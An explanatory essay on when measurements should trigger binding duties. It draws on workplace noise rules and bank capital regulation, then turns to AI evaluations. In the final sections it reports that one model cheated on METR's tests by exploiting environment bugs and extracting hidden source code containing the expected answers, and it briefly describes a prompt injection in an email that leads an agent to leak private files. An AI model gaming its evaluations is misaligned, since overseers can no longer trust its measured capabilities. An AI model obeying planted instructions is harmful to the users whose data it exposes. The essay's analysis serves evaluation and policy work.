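# Binding deployment rules and advisory scores for AI systems: how a measurement becomes an obligation

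## What a score does and what a rule does

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) systems test them before release, and many of the companies and public bodies that use the systems run their own tests. A test result can serve as advice, which the people deciding whether to put a system into service may consider and then set aside. It can also fall under a binding rule, which requires someone to add safeguards, wait or stop if the result passes a stated threshold. Regulators of factories, banks and nuclear plants had to choose between advice and binding rules long before AI developers did. The regulation of workplace noise is a simple example of this choice.

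### One noise level, three effects

A machine hall in the United States with a steady noise level of 87 A-weighted decibels (dBA) through an eight-hour shift is above two official thresholds and below a third. (The dBA scale discounts very low frequencies in order to predict harm to hearing.) The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a federal research institute, recommends a limit of 85 dBA averaged over eight hours. The regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), sets two thresholds in its standard, *Occupational noise exposure*. The first is an "action level", also an average of 85 dBA. At or above that level, the employer must monitor the noise, tell workers the results, offer them free hearing tests every year, supply hearing protectors and run training. The second is a permissible limit of 90 dBA. Above that limit, the employer must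 reduce the noise with whatever engineering or administrative controls are feasible, and use ear protection to make up any shortfall. Because the hall is at 87 dBA, the standard does not require anyone to quieten the machines.

The agencies also count differently. Both convert noise and time into a dose, where 100 percent is a full day's allowance. NIOSH halves the permitted time for every 3 decibels and OSHA for every 5, so the hours allowed at a level L are

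- NIOSH: T = 8 / 2^((L − 85)/3)
- OSHA: T = 8 / 2^((L − 90)/5)

The same sound can produce different noise doses, depending on the procedure. At 87 dBA, NIOSH's formula allows about 5 hours of exposure a day and OSHA's about 12. An eight-hour shift at that level is about 159 percent of NIOSH's daily dose and 66 percent of OSHA's, which is above OSHA's action level of 50 percent. But the calculation for OSHA's 90 dBA limit leaves out all noise below 90 dBA, according to OSHA's technical manual, so the dose from a steady 87 dBA is 0 percent.

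That is why a measurement, for the purposes of a rule, is the result of a stated procedure and not just a number. An advisory score is a number or rating that a decision-maker may or must consider but is free to act against. For the employer, the 159 percent is an advisory score. A trigger is the exact condition that brings a duty into force, here an eight-hour average of 85 dBA or more. A threshold rule joins a trigger to a duty, so that a measurement beyond a stated value requires somebody to act. OSHA's action level and its permissible limit are both threshold rules. They are also binding rules, because they fix what the employer must do and someone other than the employer can enforce them. In 2026 OSHA can impose a penalty of up to $16,550 for a serious violation and up to $165,514 for a willful or repeated one. Discretion is the decision-maker's freedom to depart from what the measurement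 suggests. The employer has wide discretion over how to respond to NIOSH's number but none over whether to offer the hearing tests.

### Rules that need no score

Some binding rules have no threshold. The government guidance *Child car seats* requires parents in Britain to deactivate the front airbag before fitting a rear-facing baby seat in the front of a car. The equivalent page for Northern Ireland, nidirect's *Child car seats, restraints and seat belts*, words the same rule as a prohibition on using such a seat where there is an active front airbag. Each is lawful alone, but the rule forbids using them together, however good the airbag is and however well the seat did in crash tests.

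This is a configuration rule. An AI system's configuration is the combination of inputs, data access, permissions and safeguards it runs with, and a configuration rule forbids a combination of properties whatever score the system has received. Somebody still has to check whether the airbag is on, but the answer is yes or no, with no borderline value to argue over. The driver can also comply by changing either property, switching off the airbag or moving the seat to the back. The British guidance has a threshold rule too, which normally requires children to use a car seat until they are 12 years old or 135 centimetres tall. For AI agents, which are AI systems that act through tools such as email as well as answering, the best-known configuration rule is Meta's Agents Rule of Two.

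### Degrees of force

Scores and rules fall on a range, from a score that anyone may ignore to a flat prohibition. The steps in between differ in who may depart from the result and what happens to someone who does.

| What the score brings about | Who may depart from it | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | Anyone | Nothing formal, though critics and customers can react |
| A duty to consider it | The decision-maker, after considering it | Ignoring the score is a breach; deciding against it is not |
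| A review | The reviewer, who decides what happens next | Skipping the review is a breach; a lenient finding is not |
| A duty to comply or explain | The decision-maker, by giving reasons | The reasons go on record and others can contest them |
| A duty to act | Nobody, outside the exceptions in the rule | A penalty, an order to put things right, or both |
| A prohibition | Nobody, outside the exceptions in the rule | The activity must stop, and a penalty may follow |

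OSHA's noise standard alone has examples of most of these. The employer must tell workers exposed at or above the action level what the monitoring found, and for the worker that figure is only information. Each year someone compares the worker's hearing test with an earlier baseline. A technician may do the comparison, but any problem result must go to an audiologist or physician, who reviews it and determines whether it needs further evaluation.

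The rules on monitoring contain a duty similar to the duty to comply or explain. Where workers move about a great deal, the employer must measure with personal samplers, unless the employer "can show that area sampling produces equivalent results." The employer may choose area sampling but must justify it. A stricter version applies once a worker's hearing has worsened by an average of 10 decibels or more at three test frequencies. The employer must then fit the worker with hearing protectors and ensure that they are worn, unless a physician determines that work neither caused nor aggravated the loss. This duty is much harder to avoid because the physician, not the employer, decides whether the exception applies.

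A duty only to consider a score is the hardest of the six to check. If a hospital board must read a safety evaluation before it buys a diagnostic system, a line in the minutes will usually satisfy the duty, and an outsider who reads that line can hardly tell how much thought the board gave the evaluation. The duty may still do some good, since a board that has read a bad result and bought the system anyway will find it awkward to claim ignorance later.

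The 90 dBA limit imposes a duty to act rather than a full prohibition on loud workplaces. A duty to act requires people to do something as part of an activity but lets the activity continue. If no feasible control brings the noise down far enough, work can go on with ear protection. The baby seat rule, by contrast, is a prohibition, because no amount of extra care by the driver makes the forbidden combination acceptable.

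Even a binding rule leaves discretion, though of a different kind. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare on the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguish three senses of the word. A sergeant told only to pick five men can choose as he likes. If he is told to pick his most experienced soldiers, he has to use judgement and can get it wrong. An umpire who rules that a runner reached second base has discretion in the sense that nobody can overturn the call. An employer looking at NIOSH's number is free to choose, like the sergeant with no further instructions. A physician deciding whether a hearing loss comes from work has a standard to apply, and so does an employer deciding which noise controls are "feasible". A rule can remove the freedom to ignore a score and still leave a lot of judgement in words like "feasible", so it helps to settle who applies them and whose decision is final.

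### How exact a rule is, and who can enforce it

How precisely a requirement is worded does not determine whether it is binding. NIOSH's advice on noise specifies 85 dBA, a 3-decibel exchange rate, and a baseline hearing test within 30 days of first exposure. An employer can disregard all of it without breaking any law because, as OSHA explains, NIOSH sends its recommendations to the regulator for use in developing enforceable standards. The United States Code's *Duties of employers and employees* (2021), by contrast, imposes a loosely worded legal duty on American employers to provide a workplace free from "recognized hazards" that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. It gives no number, procedure or list of hazards. Perry (2015), in *The OSH Act*, a legal overview for Congress, notes that the Secretary of Labor enforces this general duty clause as well as the detailed standards.

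Words like "must" and "should" don't reliably show whether a statement is binding. NIOSH writes that employers "must" provide a hearing loss prevention programme when workers are repeatedly exposed to noise at or above 85 dBA, but it has no power to make them. OSHA's standard is law, but it says impact noise "should not" exceed a peak of 140 decibels, which leaves it unclear whether this is a duty. The standard is clearer about its appendices, making five of them mandatory and stating that the other two are informational and create no additional obligations.

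Political scientists and lawyers have drawn this distinction for treaties. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) divides a rule's legal character into obligation (whether the parties are legally bound), precision (how unambiguously the rule defines the conduct) and delegation (whether third parties have authority to interpret and apply it), each of which can vary independently. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer was binding but mostly general. The 1987 Montreal Protocol was binding and precise but gave third parties little authority. Many technical standards are precise but not binding. Exactness corresponds to precision in this scheme, and enforceability, as the noise example uses it, requires both obligation and delegation.

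Abbott and colleagues also explain when vagueness is tolerable. "Do not drive faster than 50 miles per hour" settles in advance what is unacceptable, while "do not drive recklessly" leaves a court to decide afterwards. That can work well where courts and agencies are strong. American and European competition law, for example, both began with broad prohibitions and grew detailed through years of decisions. Where no such body exists, the people governed by a vague rule interpret it themselves, and they have every reason to do so in their own favour. A vague rule with a strong enforcer may well therefore constrain people more than a precise one without an enforcer. Abbott and colleagues say further research is needed on whether binding and non-binding agreements lead to substantially different behaviour when no third party has strong authority. They also point out that a precise rule can constrain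 less than a vague one. Drivers who normally do 50 might slow to 40 if told to "drive slowly", but would not slow down at all for a limit of 55.

### Where a rule gets its force

The 90 dBA limit has kept its value while its legal form, the people it binds and the people who can enforce it have changed. OSHA's technical manual gives the history. The limit began as advice from the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists, a private scientific association. In 1969 the federal government imposed it on companies with federal contracts worth more than $10,000, and after the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 it became the basis of OSHA's general standard. NIOSH recommended 85 dBA in 1972, but an OSHA advisory committee stayed with 90 in 1973. OSHA did not add the hearing programme at 85 until it amended the standard in 1981 and 1983.

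A legislature writes a statute, and only the legislature can change it. The general duty clause, for example, is part of a statute. A regulator's directive gets its force from a statute, but the regulator writes it and can revise it. Examples include OSHA's noise standard and the deadlines by which American federal agencies must patch certain software flaws. A contract condition binds only those who sign the contract, and the other party enforces it by withholding payment or ending the contract. The 1969 noise limit was backed by a statute but worked much like a contract condition, because a firm that didn't want federal business could ignore it.

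An internal rule is one that an organisation sets for itself and can change or waive on its own. It can be better than the law. OSHA concedes that many of its chemical limits, most of which date from around 1970, are outdated, and reports that many large firms have felt obliged to add stricter guidelines of their own. Inside such a firm, the guideline may be mandatory, and a supervisor who breaks it may lose her job. But if management drops the guideline, no outsider can object on legal grounds. Capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which AI developers say in their own policies that they will strengthen safeguards, can likewise bind a company's engineers while leaving the company free to change them.

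### Evaluating and deploying an AI model

In an AI model evaluation, evaluators give a model a set of tasks under stated conditions and score its output. To measure how well a language model can attack software, for example, they might assemble 100 programs with known flaws, decide which tools the model may use and how many attempts it gets, and count the programs it breaks into. A score of 40 describes that model, with those tools, on those programs; better tools or more attempts might raise it. Other evaluations measure tendency, such as how often a model goes along with a harmful request in ordinary use, or test safeguards by trying to get round them. These results are not interchangeable, since a model may be able to write an attack and still refuse nearly every time a user asks. None of them measures harm directly. OSHA's noise standard addresses this problem by requiring yearly tests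 of workers' hearing as well as measurements of the noise. The closest equivalent for AI is monitoring a system after its release, which is too late to inform the decision to release it.

Deploying a model can involve several separate acts. A trained model is essentially a very large file of numbers. The developer can let its own staff use it, offer it to customers over the internet while keeping the file and the power to switch it off, or publish the file, which it cannot then recall. The deployer also adds instructions, filters, monitoring and limits on who may sign up. For an agent, the deployer must also choose which tools it can operate, which accounts and data it can reach, and which actions need a person's approval. One company might use a model to summarise whatever text users paste in, while another uses the same model to read all incoming mail and send replies. The model's evaluation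 score is the same at both companies, but only the second has to worry that a stranger's email contains planted text that the system will follow as an instruction (a prompt injection), causing it to send out private files. A rule on "deployment" therefore has to specify which act it governs, whether that is first use by staff, public release, or a new permission for an agent already in use.

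## Deciding whether a measurement should trigger mandatory action

Whether to act on a measurement is one question, and whether to compel somebody to act on it is another. The arithmetic for acting is short. Suppose a company is about to release an AI system that has a probability p of being dangerous. Releasing a dangerous system causes a loss L. Stopping the release costs C, in delay or extra safeguards, whether or not the system was dangerous. On average it pays to stop when

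- p × L > C, which is the same as p > C / L

The critical probability is the probability of danger above which a company should stop a release. It equals C / L, where C is the cost of stopping and L is the loss from a dangerous release. If stopping costs $2 million and a dangerous release costs $100 million, the critical probability is 2 percent, so the company should stop even a system that is 97 percent likely to be safe. This assumes that stopping prevents the whole loss. If it prevents only a fraction e of the loss, the critical probability rises to C / (e × L), which is 4 percent when e is one half.

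So far this is only advice. Someone who knows the three numbers and cares about the whole loss will follow it voluntarily, and can also use facts that the rule's author never saw. Making the action mandatory is worthwhile only if the people deciding would otherwise do worse than a mechanical rule. When the possible loss is large, even people with fairly good judgment can do worse than the rule.

### An invented example

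All the numbers here are made up. Of 100 AI systems awaiting release, 5 are dangerous. A test catches 90 percent of the dangerous systems and wrongly flags 5 percent of the safe ones. On average it sorts them like this:

| | Dangerous | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4.5 | 4.75 | 9.25 |
| Not flagged | 0.5 | 90.25 | 90.75 |

A flagged system has about a 49 percent chance of being dangerous, and an unflagged one about 0.6 percent. The critical probability, given the costs above, is 2 percent, which falls between them, so the best use of the test is to stop every flagged system and release the rest. On average, this costs $68.5 million, made up of $18.5 million for stopping 9.25 systems and $50 million for releasing 0.5 dangerous ones. Releasing every system would cost $500 million, and stopping every system would cost $200 million.

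Suppose a reviewer may override the flag. Each false alarm she waives saves $2 million. Each true alarm she waives costs $98 million, the $100 million loss minus the $2 million saved by not stopping. If she waived every flag, she would save $9.5 million on the 4.75 false alarms and lose $441 million on the 4.5 true ones. To improve on the rule, she must therefore waive false alarms at more than about 46 times the rate at which she waives true ones (441 / 9.5). If she waives half of the false alarms, she can waive only about 1 percent of the true ones before the losses exceed the savings.

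The demand on her is much lighter if a dangerous release costs $10 million. Waiving every true alarm would then lose 4.5 × 8 = $36 million, and the ratio falls to about 4. In general,

- required ratio = (odds that a flagged system is dangerous) × (L / C − 1)

It seems reasonable to expect a ratio of 4 from a competent reviewer, but not 46. Suppose her judgement is just as accurate as the test and independent of it. If she waives the flag whenever she thinks a system is safe, she waives 95 percent of the false alarms and 10 percent of the true ones, a ratio of 9.5. On average, her overrides save about $5 million when a dangerous release costs $10 million, but lose about $35 million when it costs $100 million.

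A reviewer who understood the arithmetic wouldn't make that mistake, though. A flagged system that she thinks is safe still has about a 9 percent chance of being dangerous, well above 2 percent, so she would leave the flag in place. In principle, more information and the freedom to use it cannot hurt someone who weighs the consequences correctly. The argument for binding her is that she may not, either because she overrates her own judgement or because somebody else will bear the consequences of her errors.

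The example's largest omission is that the reviewer could also stop systems that the test passed. Catching every dangerous system that the test misses would save 0.5 × 98 = $49 million, about five times the most she could save by waiving false alarms. Even if she also wrongly stopped 24 safe systems, she would still save money overall. So it may make sense to let reviewers be stricter than the test but not more lenient.

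The example also assumes that we know how many systems are dangerous and how often the test is wrong, which is often doubtful for AI tests. It assumes that developers won't change their systems, but developers who lose $2 million each time a system is flagged probably will, either to make their systems safer or just to pass the test. It ignores the cost of the review, and it uses averages, which suit a regulator with hundreds of similar cases better than a company making one decision that could kill people.

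### Conditions that favour a binding rule

In the formula for the required ratio, as L grows relative to C, the reviewer must be more discriminating to justify leaving the decision to her. Severe harm therefore favours a binding rule. Irreversible harm does too, because a company can release a wrongly stopped system later but cannot recall a model's file after publishing it.

A valid measurement matters because the ratio also depends on the odds that a flag is right. If the test flagged 30 percent of the safe systems instead of 5 percent, the ratio would fall from 46 to about 8, even with a $100 million loss. A mandatory rule also needs a known remedy. If nobody knows how to make a flagged system safe, the rule can only order a delay or a ban, which raises C, or order something that may not work, which lowers the loss it prevents.

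The decision also depends on how much of the loss the company would bear. If it would bear only $4 million of a $100 million loss, its own critical probability is 2 / 4, or 50 percent. A flagged system has a 49 percent probability of being dangerous, so the company would release it, and given its own costs that would be the correct choice. A binding rule can fix this, as can making the company liable for more of the harm, but better information will not.

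The case for discretion is weaker when time is short, because a reviewer with an hour to decide can learn little beyond the test result. If she is guessing, she waives true and false alarms at the same rate, so the ratio of the two rates is 1. Large numbers of similar cases also favour a rule, because its authors study the problem once and everyone else reuses the answer. Finally, outsiders must be able to detect a breach. If they can see neither the test result nor the release, a company can treat a nominally binding rule as advice.

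A rule will probably fail if its measurement is invalid or nobody can check it, however severe the harm is. Short deadlines and large numbers of cases make a rule more attractive only if it is workable.

### The case for discretion

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) defines a rule as a legal command whose content is set before people act, such as a 50-mile-per-hour speed limit, and a standard as one whose content a court decides afterwards, such as a ban on reckless driving. Rules take more work to write because lawmakers must study the problem in advance. Standards take more work to apply because everyone they cover must predict what a court will decide, and the court must work out an answer in each case. The advance study is worthwhile for a situation that comes up thousands of times. If the situation is rare or differs each time, most of that study is wasted, and it takes less work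 to wait and judge the cases that occur. Someone who writes a duty today for a kind of AI agent that nobody has built may well tie it to the wrong measurement.

The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer argues in *Playing by the Rules* (1991) that rules generalise and so will sometimes give the wrong answer. A restaurant that bans dogs because they disturb diners will keep out a quiet guide dog but let in a noisy parrot. If the owner told staff to admit any animal that seemed harmless, they would be applying the reason for the ban instead of the ban itself. A test threshold will likewise stop some systems that are safe for reasons the test cannot detect, and pass others that are dangerous in ways nobody thought to test.

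Part of this objection applies more to crude rules than to binding ones. Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, distinguishes how detailed a command is from when those details are decided. The restaurant can write an exception for guide dogs into its ban, and a reviewer with complete freedom may in practice follow a rule of thumb cruder than a regulation. But more detail helps only with cases that somebody foresaw. The strongest argument for discretion is that the person deciding the case may know something decisive that nobody considered when writing the rule.

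Neither Kaplow nor Schauer thinks this settles the matter. Kaplow argues that people are more likely to comply with a rule announced beforehand than with a standard whose meaning is decided later, because they can more easily find out what the rule requires. Schauer accepts that an ideal decision-maker would do better without rules, but defends rules for people who make mistakes. How good the actual decision-makers are is therefore partly an empirical question. American bank supervision offers some evidence, because supervisors have applied both a discretionary rating and a binding trigger to the same banks for more than thirty years.

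### Ratings and capital ratios in bank supervision

A poor rating from bank examiners in the United States creates a strong expectation of action but no firm duty. Examiners score each bank from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) on capital adequacy, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk (CAMELS). They also give the bank a composite rating, which is not an average of the six. According to *Bank Supervision* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office, the Federal Reserve, which supervises some of the banks, generally responds to a composite 3 with informal action, such as a memorandum of understanding, and to a 4 or 5 with formal action, such as a cease-and-desist order. Its examiners also weigh ten factors in deciding whether to step up their response to a problem. These include the number of unresolved concerns and management's willingness to correct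 them, and the list ends with "any other circumstances" that warrant action.

The binding trigger uses capital, which is roughly what would be left for a bank's owners if it paid everything it owed. Capital absorbs losses before they reach the Deposit Insurance Fund. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) uses this fund to repay insured depositors when a bank fails. Under a 1991 law on prompt corrective action, regulators sort banks into five categories by their capital ratios. eCFR's *Capital measures and capital category definitions*, the online text of the federal regulation, gives these figures for banks under the Federal Reserve:

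| Category | Total capital | Tier 1 capital | Common equity tier 1 | Leverage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 8% or more | 6.5% or more | 5% or more |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 6% or more | 4.5% or more | 4% or more |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | Below 6% | Below 4.5% | Below 4% |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Below 4% | Below 3% | Below 3% |
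| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less, whatever the other ratios | | | |

Tier 1 and common equity tier 1 are successively narrower definitions of capital. The first three ratios compare capital with assets weighted by risk, so that safer assets count for less, while the leverage ratio uses no risk weights. A bank that misses any one of the minimums falls out of the top two categories and becomes undercapitalised. Some large banks must meet an additional leverage ratio, and small community banks can opt for a simpler test.

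The duties are in the U.S. Code's *Banks and Banking*. No bank may pay a dividend that would leave it undercapitalised. Below that level the duties increase:

- **Undercapitalised.** The bank must submit a plan to restore its capital, generally within 45 days, and the regulator must generally decide on the plan within 60 days of receiving it. Until the regulator accepts the plan, the bank may not grow. It may buy companies, open branches or enter new lines of business only if the regulator has accepted the plan, the bank is carrying it out and the regulator finds that the move would further it, or if the FDIC's board approves the move instead.
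- **Significantly undercapitalised.** The regulator must take at least one action from a list that includes making the bank sell shares, merge, shrink or dismiss directors. The law presumes in favour of some of these, such as a share sale or merger, unless the regulator determines that they would not help. The bank needs written approval to give senior executives bonuses or pay rises. An undercapitalised bank that fails to produce or carry out an acceptable plan gets the same treatment.
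- **Critically undercapitalised.** Within 90 days the regulator must appoint a receiver or, if the FDIC agrees, a conservator to take over the bank. It may take some other action only if the FDIC agrees and the regulator documents why that would work better, and the decision lapses after another 90 days unless the regulator renews it. If the bank's capital is still critical on average in the quarter starting 270 days after it entered the category, the regulator must appoint a receiver. To escape this, the bank has to meet four financial conditions, including positive net worth, and the heads of both agencies must certify that they do not expect it to fail.

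The law binds the regulator as well as the bank, and the regulator's discretion shrinks as the bank's capital falls. The regulator has many choices when a bank is undercapitalised, but once capital is critically low, closure is the default and the regulator has to keep justifying anything else.

Regulators can be stricter than the ratios require. According to eCFR, the Federal Reserve may treat a bank as one category lower if the bank is in an unsafe condition, or if it has not corrected a less-than-satisfactory rating on any CAMELS component other than capital. Examiners' ratings can therefore trigger some of the binding duties. But the Federal Reserve does not have to use this power, and it cannot use it to move a bank into the critical category.

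### Why Congress removed discretion

The 1991 law followed the failure of large numbers of banks and savings-and-loan associations, lenders that specialised in home mortgages. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) reports that critics blamed federal regulators for failing to take timely and forceful action. A regulator can postpone an embarrassing failure by leaving an insolvent bank open in the hope that it will recover, a practice known as forbearance. The bank's owners also have a reason to gamble, because they keep the winnings if a risky investment succeeds but bear only a small share of the loss (L in the formula) if it fails. The insurance fund bears most of that loss.

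Most of the conditions for a binding rule held. The losses were large, and raising new capital or closing the bank was a known, if unpleasant, remedy. Thousands of banks reported the same ratios, so rulemakers could study the problem once for all of them. Congress also made it easier to detect a breach by the regulators. Whenever a bank failure costs the insurance fund more than a set amount, now $50 million, the inspector general must investigate and report on how the regulator supervised the bank.

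Capital's validity as a measurement was the doubtful condition. In *Evaluation of Prompt Regulatory Action Implementation* (2011), the Offices of Inspector General of the FDIC, Treasury and Federal Reserve identify capital's lag as an indicator as one of the lessons from the 1980s that bear on the law. Bad lending and weak management tend to show up first, and capital falls only when the bank recognises the losses. Congress nevertheless made capital the trigger for the strictest duties. A separate section of the law provides standards for operations, management and asset quality, and changes in 1994 left regulators considerable flexibility over how and when to use it.

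### What reviews found after the 2008 crisis

Prompt corrective action was seldom needed in its first fifteen years. Four banks failed in 2004, and none failed from June 2004 through January 2007. The financial crisis followed, and 157 banks failed in 2010 alone.

The three Offices of Inspector General reviewed the period from January 2006 to March 2010. Of 8,494 insured institutions, 489 became undercapitalised, and 291 of these failed. Those 291 made up about 90 percent of all failures, so few banks failed without triggering the rule. In a sample of 111 undercapitalised banks, the Offices found that regulators had generally done what the law required. They concluded that the law had limited forbearance and helped prevent seriously troubled banks from taking large risks to rebuild their capital, so the rule appears to have achieved its narrowest aim.

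Its effect on losses is less encouraging. GAO found that every bank that failed in this period after going through the process caused a loss to the insurance fund. As a share of assets, those losses were comparable to those from failed banks that had never gone through it. The inspectors general had preliminary figures suggesting that loss rates were higher than in the 1980s and early 1990s, though FDIC officials thought the comparison premature.

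These comparisons are weak evidence against the rule. They count only banks that failed, so they leave out any that raised capital in time because of the rule. Regulators told GAO that the threat encouraged banks to do so. No one knows what the same regulators would have done with these banks if they had been free to wait. But 60 percent of the undercapitalised banks failed, which suggests that banks usually reached the trigger when few remedies were left.

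Supervisors had the information to act sooner. GAO found that more than 80 percent of the failed banks had been on a regulatory watch list, for more than a year on average. It also found that in many cases regulators took no enforcement action, or acted only in the final days before a bank failed or came under the capital rule. The inspectors general reported a somewhat better record. In their sample, 86 percent of the undercapitalised banks were under formal enforcement actions, most of which regulators had imposed before the banks' capital fell too low. Even so, their reviews of individual failures often concluded that regulators should have intervened earlier, and that regulators still found it hard to restrain a bank while its risky business was profitable. Bank supervisors had the freedom to be stricter than the test, which was the most valuable kind of discretion in the invented example,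 but they used it inconsistently.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023 without setting off the capital trigger. At the end of 2022, its holding company had a common equity tier 1 ratio of 12 percent, above the average for similarly sized banks, according to GAO. A bank needs 6.5 percent to count as well capitalised on that measure.

Federal Reserve OIG's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), a mandatory report on the bank's failure, explains how it got into trouble. The bank's deposits came largely from technology companies and their investors, and over 94 percent of the deposits were uninsured. It had put much of the money into long-term government and mortgage-backed bonds while interest rates were low. As rates rose from 0.25 percent in March 2022 to 4.5 percent in December, the market value of those bonds fell. On 8 March 2023 the holding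 company announced that it had sold bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and planned to raise $2 billion in capital. Customers asked to withdraw about $42 billion the next day and another $100 billion the day after. The FDIC later estimated the loss to the insurance fund at about $16.1 billion.

The ratios stayed high because accounting rules let a bank value bonds at cost if it intends to hold them to maturity. Kupiec (2023), in testimony to the Senate banking committee, argued that the bank would likely have been insolvent by early March if it had valued its assets at market prices. As with the machine hall, where the noise dose was 159 percent under one formula and 0 percent under another, the bank could look healthy or insolvent depending on how it was measured. The law's timetable would hardly have helped by then either, since it allows 45 days for a capital plan and the run by depositors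 took two days.

The examiners' ratings did not do much better. In March 2019 examiners formally told the bank to improve how it managed liquidity risk, the risk of running short of cash. They still gave it a 1 for liquidity, the best possible score, because they judged that it had ample sources of funds, and they gave it another 1 in each of the next two full examinations. In 2021 they found "foundational shortcomings" in its liquidity planning. The composite rating stayed at 2 until August 2022, when it worsened to 3, while the liquidity rating worsened only to 2. The Federal Reserve began an informal enforcement action in July 2022 and had not finished it when the bank failed eight months later. In its own review, the Federal Reserve (2023) concluded that its supervisors had not acted forcefully enough.

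GAO concludes that Congress should consider adding triggers based on factors other than capital, such as interest rate risk, concentrated assets or poor management. Federal Reserve officials told GAO that more specific criteria could leave examiners little room for judgment when new risks emerge. FDIC officials saw benefits in such triggers and expected the costs to be low, but warned that the factors behind past crises might not matter in the next one. Kupiec thought supervisors already had ample powers to deal with any serious problem they found. He may be right, but supervisors' failure to use their powers was a problem Congress tried to solve in 1991.

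The FDIC's warning is harder to answer. A trigger based on the share of loans in default, an obvious addition after the 2008 crisis, would probably have missed Silicon Valley Bank, whose troubled assets were bonds with little risk of default and whose asset quality rating was a steady 2. A trigger based on the liquidity rating would have missed it too. Such a rule would also require supervisors to act on a score they assign themselves, and an examiner may be slower to downgrade a bank knowing that this will force a confrontation. Rapid growth would have been a better signal. The bank's assets grew by 198 percent from 2019 to 2021, against a median of 33 percent for 19 similar banks. But that measure is easy to pick in hindsight, and a fair test would also count the fast-growing banks that came to no harm.

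One compromise is to attach a lighter duty to the earlier, less certain signal. In August 2023 the FDIC told its examiners to consider enforcement action whenever a bank had left a serious concern uncorrected at the end of an examination cycle. An examiner who decides against it must justify the decision in writing to regional managers, who can disagree. Signature Bank failed two days after Silicon Valley Bank. The FDIC had raised concerns about its liquidity in 2018 that were still unresolved when it failed, but took enforcement action only the day before the failure. GAO found that the new procedure would have required examiners to consider enforcement as early as 2019, but not to take it. FDIC officials said they planned to go further and make escalation the expected response. As of February 2026 Congress had not acted on the proposal for new triggers, and that August Federal Reserve staff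 told GAO that they were still evaluating their own criteria.

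## Checking that the measurement can bear an obligation

Silicon Valley Bank stayed above the capital thresholds because its ratios left out the losses on its bonds. Anyone drafting a threshold rule should look for faults like that before turning a measurement into a trigger. A sensible order is to check whether the test measures the danger the rule is about, whether a second tester would get the same result, how large the error is, how much the result depends on the test set-up, and whether the tested party can influence the result. A number that does badly on one of these checks can still be useful as advice, because a reader can allow for its faults, but in a threshold rule somebody has to write that allowance in.

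### Does the test measure the danger?

OpenAI tracks its models' coding ability under the Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. For about 18 months, SWE-bench Verified was a standard test of that ability. It has 500 problems from real open-source software. The model writes a fix for each problem, and the fix counts if it passes tests the model cannot see.

OpenAI put together SWE-bench Verified in 2024 and later audited part of it, reporting the results in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that one of OpenAI's models had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 59.4 percent of these problems. In 35.5 percent of the 138, the tests required particular details of the solution, such as a function name that the problem description never mentioned.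 In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for features that nobody had asked for.

About 82 of the 500 problems, or 16 percent, are faulty. (The 59.4 percent applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which were ones its model found hard.) The faulty problems make a capable model look weaker than it is. But OpenAI also found a fault that makes models look stronger than they are. Every leading model it probed could reproduce parts of some original fixes or problem descriptions, so it must have seen them in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Because the errors run in both directions and their sizes are unknown, a rule based on this test could produce both misses and false alarms, and adjusting the threshold would not fix both.

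A sound test can still measure only part of a danger. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reported in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the developer Anthropic, succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert-level hacking exercises. Because these exercises test skills separately, AISI also built "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that it estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and got through 22 steps on average. A duty triggered at 50 percent would therefore apply if the rule used the score on separate exercises (73 percent) or the average share of steps completed (69 percent), but not if it used the share of attacks completed (30 percent). For a rule about the takeover of whole networks, complete attacks are the obvious measure.

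Even a well-chosen measure may not predict what happens after release. Epoch AI, a research organisation, notes that sceptics have pointed to GPT-5.5, which matches Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks but did not lead to a catastrophe when it launched. The benchmarks may overstate the danger, or safeguards and defenders may have prevented a catastrophe.

### Would a second tester get the same result?

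Two testers can disagree even when they start from identical data. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon". This is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had run on the same test software. By cheating METR means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. The time horizon depends on what the tester does with these attempts:

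| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR considers reliable |

The lowest and highest results differ by a factor of more than 20. If a rule required extra safeguards at 50 hours, the model would need them under the second and third treatments but not under the first. It is hard to say which treatment is right, because a model that cheats on a task might or might not have solved it without cheating. The interval in the middle row runs from less than two working days to more than five working years.

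METR does not regard any of these figures as robust. It still concluded, from other benchmark results and the long-term trend, that the model was not far ahead of its rivals and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement. This is a reasonable use of weak evidence in an advisory judgement. But if a rule had made the time horizon its trigger, the developer and the regulator could each have pointed to a figure that suited them. A rule that depends on a test like this should state how to count cheating.

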